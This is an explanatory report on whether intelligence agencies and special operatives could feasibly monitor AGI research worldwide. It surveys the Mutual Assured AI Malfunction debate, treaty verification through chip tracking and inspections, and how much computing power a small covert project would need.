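# Monitoring AGI research worldwide through intelligence agencies and special operatives, and whether it is feasible

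## What it would mean to monitor AGI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Monitoring AGI research means finding out which groups in the world are trying to build it, including those that want to keep their work secret. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how difficult such monitoring would be. He expected that any state that foresaw superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would want to control the projects closest to building it, at home and if possible abroad.

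Bostrom's impression in 2014 was that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for AGI research. He attributed this to a general belief that superintelligence was far off, and predicted that the major agencies would start watching the relevant groups and individuals once respected scientists thought it was near. The Manchester academic Mark Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, finds this politically naive, partly because Bostrom writes as if technology firms were not already involved in national security. The complaint is fair, and it affects what agencies would need to monitor. Where companies and security services already work closely, an agency can learn about the companies in its own country by asking them. The real intelligence problem is learning about foreign projects and undeclared ones.

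According to Bostrom, the difficulty of monitoring AGI research depends on the agency's aim. To keep track of the leading project, an agency may only need to watch the few projects with the most resources. To prevent all work outside authorised institutions, it would have to watch far more widely, because many small projects and individuals can make some progress. Projects that need a lot of physical capital are easier to watch, and Bostrom's example was whole brain emulation, an attempt to copy the workings of a human brain into software. He wrote that AI research needs only a personal computer, and some of the theory needs only pen and paper. He still thought an agency could identify most of the capable people from their papers, degrees, conference talks and forum posts. Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for a reading group, that he worried more about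 a small project whose founders meant to keep it secret from the start.

The idea that a personal computer is enough for this research is out of date for the leading systems. Developers now train them on many thousands of specialised chips, which makes them the kind of capital-heavy project that Bostrom thought easier to watch. It is less clear that dangerous work will remain limited to such projects, since the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.

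### Aims and targets

An intermediate aim, between following the leader and finding every group, is to follow every serious project, meaning any with enough chips, money and skilled staff to reach the frontier within a few years. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, put the number of projects actively pursuing AGI at several dozen. A large agency could keep files on that many, but it would struggle to know whether its list was complete.

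The aims differ most in how much error they allow. If an agency only wants to follow the leader, missing a dangerous group does little harm so long as that group is well behind. If it wants to find every group, one miss can defeat the purpose. Looking harder reduces misses but brings false alarms about harmless groups, which take a lot of work to clear up. Bostrom pointed out that an ordinary software project could serve as a front, and that only careful analysis of its code would show what it was for. Such analysis takes so much highly skilled labour that an agency could examine only a few suspects this closely.

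The difficulty also depends on whom the agency is looking for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes three kinds of group that might break a future international ban on such research. They are established organisations such as OpenAI and DeepSeek that are generally law-abiding; secret state projects with good security and perhaps hidden data centres; and rogue academics or poorly funded researchers, who would probably make progress slowly or through some new approach, if at all. An agency monitoring AGI research would face a similar range of targets, from known companies to small, isolated groups.

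An isolated group develops its AI on computers physically separated from the internet by what engineers call an air gap. Outsiders cannot reach the machines through the network, but the group still has to obtain chips, draw electricity and employ people. A covert state project might well have thousands of staff behind an air gap, while plenty of small groups work online in plain view. A group that is both small and isolated is especially hard to monitor because it makes few purchases for anyone to notice and has no outside connection to tap.

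Scher also separates violators the authorities know about from those they do not. Governments can agree to inspect a known organisation, but the main difficulty with an unknown one is detecting that it exists. This complicates even the modest aim of following the leader, which means watching the best-resourced projects and works if those projects are in the open. If a state could have put its money into a secret project, an agency cannot tell who leads until it has searched for that project and ruled it out.

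### Existence, progress and intentions

An agency may know that a project exists but not how advanced it is, or know both but not what the owners intend to do with the result. Libya's nuclear programme is a well-documented example. A US presidential commission compared what American agencies had believed about Libya with what inspectors found after the Libyan government renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons in December 2003. *Case Study*, the commission's chapter on Libya, found that the agencies had been accurate about which nuclear equipment the country possessed but less accurate about what it could do with that equipment. In 2001 they judged that Libya could have a weapon as early as 2007, although an estimate two years earlier had given 2015. The inspections showed that the 2007 date was unrealistic. The commission blamed a habit of equating procurement with capability, which it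 thought came partly from the volume of reporting on purchases that analysts received.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A count of chips gives a rough upper limit on what a project could train in a given time, but it is weak evidence of whether the staff know how to train it.

The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found that American agencies knew "disturbingly little" about the weapons programmes of many of the country's most dangerous adversaries, and even less about their intentions. In Libya's case, political analysts had noticed that giving up the weapons would be a natural next step for the country's leader, Muammar Qadafi, but they felt unable to conclude that he would take it while Libya was still buying components. Intentions are probably harder to read with AI, because a data centre that serves a commercial chatbot can look much like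 one that trains a military system. A government might also hide a project simply because it fears theft.

Levin and Maas suggest inferring hidden progress from behaviour. If a laboratory suddenly seeks far more money, or a government starts putting opaque funds into private partnerships, it may know of progress that isn't public. In 2020 they also took the absence of persistent rumours about a secret American or Chinese programme as evidence that none existed. That inference depends on the assumption that such programmes leak.

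### How developers make frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Scher names compute, algorithms (the methods) and data as the main inputs to its progress. Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips.

A developer collects an enormous body of text, code and images and runs it through a mathematical model spread across thousands of chips. The model predicts a missing or following piece of the data, and the software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the next prediction. After many repetitions, the developer has a general model, which it refines for particular kinds of task. A growing share of recent improvement comes from this refinement, called post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international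 scientific review.

A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model. Training a frontier model takes large facilities and a long time, but a group that steals or downloads the weights skips that stage and leaves none of its traces. An agency therefore has to consider copies of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world total had passed 15 million. Analysts measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the same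 scientific review, reports that the largest runs of 2025 likely used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it sustains 40 per cent of that in training, 100,000 of them pass 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of that many H100s at about 130 megawatts. A cluster of this size is therefore a big industrial installation, but it makes up less than one per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a count of the world's chips could miss a hidden one.

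Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the stock of AI chips, with Google holding around 5 million H100e. But the companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. An agency could therefore know who owns every large data centre without knowing who is training models there or what they are training.

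The other inputs are much harder to see from outside. Data and methods are information, which people can copy or carry in their heads. Skilled staff are scarce for now, and Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. He regards chips and data centres as the only input with a notable physical footprint, but research needs relatively few chips.

### Ways of collecting intelligence

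In *What is Intelligence?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, lists six collection disciplines: signals, imagery, geospatial, measurement and signature, human, and open-source intelligence. All six have some use in monitoring AI projects.

Scher and Thiergart note that analysts can use satellite photographs to spot the construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants, but that the photographs are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Geospatial intelligence combines images with maps and other location data, for example to check whether a large new building stands beside a new power line. Measurement and signature intelligence uses physical properties such as heat, vibration or radiation. A busy data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, which thermal sensors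 can pick up, and geophysical sensors can help detect underground digging. Analysts may still be unable to tell from these readings what a site is for.

In arms control, "national technical means" are the satellites and other sensors that a state uses to check on another state without its help. Under the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile systems, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, borrows that language.

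Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. An agency monitoring an AI project might intercept messages between the developer, its data-centre operator and its chip supplier. An air gap protects the training computers from interception, but not a supplier's email. Financial intelligence is not on ODNI's list, but Scher and Thiergart include it because AI development is so expensive. Investigators would follow payments for chips and data-centre components, looking for purchases that do not fit the buyer's declared business.

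Human intelligence is information gathered from people. Some of it comes from recruited spies, but according to ODNI most is collected by people who work openly, such as military attachés and the officers who debrief willing sources. For AI, the most useful source might be an engineer who describes a secret laboratory after leaving it, or who reports on it while still working there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes, along with records of who has held each chip, could still work if a developer split its computing over relatively small clusters. Satellite photographs help least in that case. But human intelligence requires somebody with access who is willing to talk, and a smaller group has fewer candidates.

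Open-source intelligence uses public material such as papers, job advertisements, news reports and company records. The research group Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' figures to estimate world chip sales, and then estimated who owns the chips. In September 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* extended the work to the computing capacity of five leading developers. Such work can do much of what is needed to follow known companies, without spies. It is less useful for finding a covert project, which could run on smuggled chips, because the estimates for China in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leave those chips out.

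Special operatives are military or intelligence personnel who secretly enter hostile territory to observe, steal, recruit or sabotage. People who think about defence already worry that they could be used against AI projects. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might set up and secure a national programme, drew on interviews with more than a hundred specialists, including elite special forces operators and intelligence professionals. For monitoring, such teams make sense only after others have identified a particular site. They might then confirm what a suspect building contains when satellites and intercepts cannot, but they would risk capture and a diplomatic crisis.

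## Four answers to whether it can be done

Much of the recent argument about monitoring AGI research began with *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's projects rather than let the rival build superintelligence. It called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

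The scheme only works if states can see what their rivals are building, and several critics challenged that assumption. Their replies and separate research on how governments could police an AI treaty contain four answers to whether such monitoring is feasible. Hendrycks and his allies think agencies can already see enough, while most of their critics think agencies cannot do so reliably. Researchers who study treaties tend to say that agencies would need help from inspectors and chip records. A fourth view is that states should not attempt a full search, because of how it would affect rival governments and scientists. Several writers hold parts of more than one view.

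### Agencies can do it

Under MAIM, a state disrupts any AI project that it sees as an imminent threat, rather than retaliating after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Its intelligence services therefore have to recognise a dangerous project before it is finished. The response would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

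The fullest case that agencies could manage this comes from Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence might design weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces. No promise of peaceful use would reassure those rivals, so they have a very strong motive to look.
2. Looking is already the agencies' job. They need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI industry, and Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to the stakes as American ones.
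3. Frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground.
4. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to find out what is going on inside.
5. The most plausible route to a decisive lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research on their successors. Most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves rivals time to disrupt the work.

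On this account, an agency can find the site because it is large, and can learn what the staff are doing because they guard their secrets badly. Developers could improve their security, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take a long time and slow the developers' research. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that mutual sabotage requires security to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep thieves and terrorists away from the technology but weak enough for rival governments to follow progress and interfere with it.

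Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a rival hardened its sites and dismissed every request for openness, other states could fairly conclude that it had hostile aims. This seems right, but it only helps if other states already know about the project.

The argument covers only great powers watching each other's biggest projects. It does not imply that an agency could find a dozen people working on a single rack of chips, though the agency would not need to if superintelligence requires an enormous site. The claim is therefore much narrower than the one Bostrom considered, which was that all work outside authorised institutions could be prevented.

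*Superintelligence Strategy* does not recommend that states rely on spies forever. It argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will be slow to accept inspections without some such pressure. They concede that poor visibility could well push states into attacking too early or for bad reasons, but they write that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

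### They cannot do it reliably

Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, agrees that states will try to watch each other but doubts that they will see well enough to act on what they find. American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead. Washington might then sabotage the project, and Beijing might retaliate. Or the analysts might miss a powerful new design for AI models, and Washington would do nothing while China reached superintelligence first. Arnold thinks either error could be disastrous, and he gives four reasons to expect errors.

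One difficulty is that the things an agency can count are poor indicators of progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses mostly on compute, chips and data centres. Arnold adds new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, which may matter just as much and are far harder to see from outside. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. He wants agencies to track all of these, along with talent and energy, but suspects that even a complete list would not be enough.

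AI progress might also be too fast for intelligence agencies to track. A government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack based on what it already knows. Waiting could be fatal if the breakthrough is real. The rival knows the government may attack, so it has a reason to strike first, and the government knows that too. Arnold cites Bostrom's fast scenario, in which the last stage of progress to superintelligence takes minutes, hours or days, and he doubts that espionage could provide a reliable answer in that time. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument holds only if progress is much slower.

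Agencies would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and several more in allied European countries, and some of them work across many sites. He thinks Chinese intelligence has the easier task for now, because Western laboratories guard their secrets badly. American agencies can learn something from the models Chinese firms release openly. Getting inside those firms is probably harder, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help once development needs less centralisation or less compute. Arnold objects that the scheme will have a gap until somebody builds the tools.

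His last problem is that spying can raise tensions. An agent who can report on a rival's progress can often steal the methods behind it, and the rival can't easily tell which the agent came for. Both sides would respond with more secrecy and counter-espionage, and they might spread false information to look less advanced than they are. Rivals can also exaggerate their progress. Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, recalls that in 1947 the Soviet Union vaguely claimed that the atomic secret was no longer a secret, which left others unsure how far it had got.

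In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equivalent to the moment in nuclear deterrence when a government sees missiles coming and knows what they mean. Development could also become less visible if developers conceal their data centres or spread the computing over many places. Even when a project operates in the open, a rival may be unable to judge how dangerous the results are. They add that the United States could make that judgement harder by deliberately obscuring the state of its own AI development.

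#### What an agency would be looking for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, points to a different weakness. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the "red line" that triggers a response. The rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it lies. The remaining four concern whether the threat is believable, whether it is big enough, and whether the rival responds to what it stands to gain and lose.

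Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI thinks this comes so late that it leaves almost no margin, since an AI system that writes software on its own for legitimate customers could switch to AI research with little outward change. Each new model also speeds up its developers' research only a little more, so no single step looks like a violation. Training a model to program well will probably make it better at AI research too, even if no one intends it, so there may be no distinct dangerous project to find.

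Even with full access to their own systems, developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can keep improving a model after its main training. A foreign agency faces the same difficulties without full access, and has to rely on spies' accounts of what the developers believe.

MIRI also argues that the plan to obtain inspections through threats is circular. A state can't credibly threaten sabotage over a red line unless it can see when a rival crosses it. If it needs inspections to see that, it must already have them before it can make the threat meant to obtain them. MIRI thinks the only alternative is a threat unconnected with dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail and might make war more likely.

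For these reasons, MIRI wants a much earlier red line, drawn at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which an agency has a fair chance of monitoring. The world would then have to stop well short of the dangerous systems and wait longer for some of the benefits of AI. MIRI is pessimistic about judging the capabilities of a rival's AI but fairly hopeful about finding the equipment.

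Turchin makes the most sweeping claim. He writes that nobody can prevent others from creating AGI because there is no world authority and no "ability to monitor all AI labs and individuals". His remedy is a worldwide surveillance system run by specialised AI, which he expects an intelligence service such as America's National Security Agency to build. The service would first use the AI to gain a decisive advantage over other states, then use that power to watch anyone who might build an unauthorised AGI and stop them before they do. Turchin calls the plan "dangerous but realistic".

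### They can do it only with inspections and chip records

A third body of work draws on arms control and covers how governments could check that others were keeping to an agreement on AI. On this view, intelligence agencies are good at finding large sites but bad at telling what they are for, and a state that meant to cheat would choose small or well-hidden ones. Inspectors and reliable records of chips could make up for much of this weakness, but both require permission.

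*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose permission they need. It calls those that need nobody's permission "national technical means", a broader use of the term than is usual in arms control.

| Method | Who has to agree | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Nobody | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Concealed or scattered sites |
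| Whistleblowers | Nobody | Undeclared sites and activities | Small, closely guarded workforces |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody | Rough computing capacity of a site | Too coarse for small violations |
| Customs data | Nobody | Unexplained imports of chips | Older or home-made chips |
| Financial intelligence | Nobody | Large or unusual purchases | Disguised buyers |
| Data-centre inspections | Suspected state | Number of chips and logs of their use | Hidden hardware, false logs |
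| Chip-factory inspections | Suspected state | Number and type of chips made | Undeclared production |
| Inspections of AI developers | Suspected state | Code, training records, staff accounts | Work done in an undeclared organisation |
| Location tracking in chips | Chip-making countries and firms | Where the chips are | Tampering, and chips already sold |
| Automatic reporting by chips | Chip-making countries and firms | Forbidden kinds of use | Tampering, and chips already sold |

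Some monitoring methods depend only partly on the consent of the state being monitored. A government can offer rewards and asylum to foreign whistleblowers without anyone's permission. But a determined state could stop its employees from making contact, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person conversations with staff, which the state would have to allow. Inspectors can also check each chip's identifying number against a declared inventory, which satellites cannot do. Wasil and colleagues expect every method to miss some things and hope that different methods will miss different things.

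#### Counting chips instead of looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that a treaty should track chips from the factory onwards rather than depend on finding secret data centres, because distributed training lets computers at separate sites work together on a single model. A project that needed 100,000 H100s could divide them among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, which they think is too little to reveal the site, and a state that had the chips could, in their view, probably hide clusters of that size. Even if splitting the project cost 30 per cent more than using a single site, a government could afford it.

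A secret AGI project would still need AI chips, and fewer than 20 factories are necessary for making them, so the supply is comparatively easy to watch at its source. In the simplest version of the plan, governments would declare the chips they had, inspectors would visit and count them, and cameras would confirm that none left the building. In a more advanced version, each chip would report its own location, but that would require chips much more resistant to tampering. Scher and Thiergart judge that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, given strong political will and some participation by the countries being monitored. Most of the technical methods they describe would need years of development before they could be used.

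Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research organisation, and colleagues propose several independent checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They want to confirm that declared computing is what its owner claims, and also that nobody is using undeclared computing on the side. They describe six "layers" for this:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
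- sensors that record physical measurements such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Each layer could detect violations on its own if states built it fully. The devices and interviews depend on the monitored state letting people in. Intelligence agencies can work without its help, but other countries may find it hard to check what the agencies report.

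Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures, public information and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a capable state could get round them. They are still useful, because a state that puts a data centre somewhere unusual to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few firms able to build it, and each additional contractor is a possible source. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies, which is another reason not to rely on inspectors alone. The plan covers thousands of chips running for several months, so it is not designed to catch a small laboratory.

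#### Checking research as well as computing

Scher addresses the harder problem of verifying a ban on certain research and lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight of them, including whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants and sting operations, are for covert projects. Twelve, such as on-site auditors and automatic code review, apply to organisations that have declared themselves. Five check how declared chips are used, for example by examining training runs for new methods. The other three are meant to stop the spread of sensitive methods, sensitive data and AI systems that can do AI research.

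The methods on Scher's list divide fairly clearly by whether they need a government's consent, though Scher doesn't sort them that way. A foreign agency can gather intelligence and reward informers without permission, but search warrants, official interviews and almost everything that applies to declared organisations or chips need a government's cooperation. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for obtaining consent in advance. Its members have accepted short-notice inspections at any facility with no right of refusal, although no member has yet demanded such an inspection.

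An agreement would also leave agencies fewer people to look for. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, as investors withdrew and most researchers obeyed the law. He calls the figure speculative. If the agreement also required owners to declare their chips, an undeclared cluster would itself be a violation, so an agency would not have to work out what the cluster was for.

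Inspecting declared data centres could also expose secret research done elsewhere. Scher accepts that researchers could test many ideas on about eight H100s, a cluster so small that it is effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert group would eventually want much more computing power. If all large clusters were under inspection, inspectors could look there for undeclared methods. This check fails against a state with large secret data centres, which Scher regards as the hardest problem. He is uncertain whether countries could verify such restrictions, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to find covert projects.

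The researchers who want inspections agreed by treaty therefore rely heavily on spies. They disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja partly about the order of events. Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage and threats to come first and inspections to grow out of them, whereas the treaty researchers assume governments have already decided to cooperate.

### They should not attempt it in full

This case combines arguments from people who worry about war, theft or civil liberties. None of them makes the whole case, and most want some monitoring.

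Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, is mainly worried about war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify an attack, partly because there is no obvious threshold for launching one. If each government believed its safety depended on spotting the critical moment, it would study the other's laboratories with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and would probably misread much of what it saw. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify, which would make calm judgment even less likely.

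Yet Mazarr also wants the "maximum possible knowledge" of Chinese and other AI programmes. He objects to tying that knowledge to threats. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep roughly level in the technology, and make their societies better able to withstand AI-related harm. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single discovery would be decisive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise look to resilience to deter conflict. If a country could cope with a rival's breakthrough, it would matter less whether its spies had seen it coming. However, Mazarr's protective measures include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for the other side to get the knowledge he wants both to have.

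The worry about theft comes from the early history of the atomic bomb. Soviet spies sent home about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American programme, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured the Soviet leadership that the design was not a trick. The Western allies had tried to corner the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the stolen design helped the Soviet Union work around the resulting shortage. The Soviet Union would have built a bomb within a few years anyway, but the spying probably saved it some time.

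The same essay draws a general lesson from a model of technological races in which the leader can devote more resources to safety when its lead is large. Spies tend to reduce the lead and increase hostility between the competitors, so people who care about safety might oppose espionage even if they don't mind which laboratory wins. But the usual defence against spies is secrecy, which leaves outsiders knowing less about the systems. Counter-espionage can also drive scientists out of the more conscientious projects.

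The spies in this history set out to copy a weapon. An agency that only wanted to monitor progress could in principle keep what it learned from its own country's developers. But it might not do so during a race, and its rivals would have no way to check.

Mistaken beliefs about a rival can be dangerous even if nobody steals or attacks anything. *Information Hazards in AI Races* examines how competitors divide spending between performance and safety, and reports that one who overestimates a rival's capability may spend too much on performance. A wide search that produced many false alarms could lead to this mistake. But the paper compares these competitors with ones who have complete information, so its finding is an argument against inaccurate monitoring more than against monitoring in general.

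The problem with monitoring every scientist is how intrusive it would be. Scher's mechanisms include software that monitors researchers' work devices, secure workplaces that ban personal devices, lie-detector tests and sting operations. He warns that without safeguards they could enable political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. Baker and colleagues also fear that verification could concentrate information and power, and they decline to recommend work on better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. If AI systems take over most of the research, inspectors could monitor the systems instead of the people, which Scher expects to raise fewer legal and moral objections. However, inspectors would then have to look for software that anyone can copy.

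A government that insists on missing nobody would end up with something like Turchin's global police system. These objections are much weaker against an agency that follows a few dozen large projects.

### The questions that divide them

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much surveillance people should accept for a given reduction in risk, and the rest is about facts.

| Question | Answer that favours the agencies | Answer that counts against them |
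|---|---|---|
| How large does a dangerous project have to be? | It needs a huge and costly data centre | A small team or many scattered sites would be enough |
| What do chips, buildings, power and money reveal? | Enough to pick out every serious project | Mainly the large projects that nobody is hiding |
| Can agencies find and follow the people involved? | Few people have the skills, and many of them talk | Secret projects can manage with a small, loyal staff, or with AI doing the research |
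| Can agencies reach isolated groups? | Suppliers, staff and visitors give them a way in | A careful group leaves them almost nothing to work with |
| Did agencies find secret weapons programmes? | Usually, and early enough to act | Often late, with serious misses and false alarms |
| Can an outsider tell how advanced a project is? | Its resources and behaviour give a fair idea | Even its own developers are often unsure |
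| How much time would a warning allow? | Months to years | Days to weeks, or less |
| Would suspected states admit inspectors? | Yes, by treaty or under pressure | No, or only at sites they choose to declare |
| How would rivals respond to a wider search? | They would tolerate it, as the Cold War powers partly did | They would hide more, race harder or strike first |

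## How small a dangerous project could be

The computing power a group needs depends heavily on whether it is testing a new idea, training a frontier model, or running a model that somebody else has trained. Researchers have tested important ideas on eight chips or fewer. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a few chips can run the trained model. An agency can concentrate on the owners of large data centres if a dangerous project has to train its own frontier model, but it might have to monitor many thousands of groups if a good idea and a small machine are enough.

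### Testing ideas on a few chips

Scher's view that eight H100s are enough for much of this research comes from an earlier paper, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett studied two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the three earlier models behind them. He listed 36 innovations that their developers had used in pretraining, the main stage of training. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware's speed. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from one machine with eight Nvidia chips of the time, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

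Researchers with no more than eight H100s could have developed about half of the 36 innovations. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s to develop.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. He left out failed attempts, the earlier work that the idea built on, and most of the later work showing that it still worked in large models. He also had no data on post-training or on the methods of companies that don't publish them. Eight H100s is therefore too low an estimate for a whole research programme. But most of these researchers had plenty of computing power and little reason to use less, so a group with less might have managed with smaller experiments.

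The hardware used for innovations that needed substantial computation has also roughly doubled each year. If that trend continues, the median such innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, though researchers may need less hardware than they use.

### Ideas that only prove themselves at scale

Jeff Dean of Google told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that his colleagues look for ideas that work at small scale, try those at medium scale, and test the ones that still work in larger experiments. He thought it very helpful to test 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full size. His colleague Noam Shazeer put the chance of success at 2 per cent, even for an idea that a brilliant researcher is certain about.

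A small group could do the early rounds of this but not the later ones. If full size is 10²⁶ operations, a test at a thousandth of that size takes 10²³, which would take a machine with eight H100s about a year at 40 per cent of its top speed. The same machine could run a test of 10²⁰ operations in nine hours. The group would soon have many promising ideas but little means of telling which would still work in a large model.

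Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a smaller company, is more optimistic about modest budgets. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he pointed out that AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition, needed only two chips. He thinks research needs some computing power but not obviously the largest amount, though more helps in building the best system. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested the Transformer became standard only because others validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

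In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure this dependence on scale. They began with an existing estimate that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed innovations from a small Transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same score. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the total was still less than a hundredfold after they added others from the literature.

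Their explanation is that a few innovations improve efficiency far more in large models than in small ones. Suppose an old method needs C operations to reach a given error and a new one needs C/f, where f is the efficiency gain. In their experiments, a model's error, above a floor that training cannot remove, falls roughly as C^(−b). If both methods have the same exponent b, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has a larger exponent, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − b_old/b_new), so it grows as developers use more computation.

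The Transformer showed this pattern when they compared it with the LSTM, an older type of network. It was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extending the curves to about 10²² operations, a typical large budget in 2023, gave an advantage of 352 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct came from the switch to the Transformer and a correction to how developers balanced model size against data. This suggests that small developers have gained much less from new methods than large developers have, and that a researcher with a small machine could overlook a very important idea.

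However, the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures depend on extrapolating the curves across several orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023 and doesn't test improvements in data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the result but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. A group confined to a small cluster might find methods that work better at that scale.

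A modern small cluster also far exceeds the "small scales" in this research. In a year, eight H100s could perform several times as many operations as the 2023 budget for which Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3,360-fold total gain. A small group today can therefore get most of the benefit of the Transformer, but it would miss methods that only become useful at 10²⁵ operations or more.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

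Algorithmic progress means reaching the same ability with less compute. Its sources include better network designs, better data, and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

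Estimates vary widely for how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a two- to sixfold fall each year, based on a 2024 study whose central figure was about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each level of ability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average fell 60-fold.

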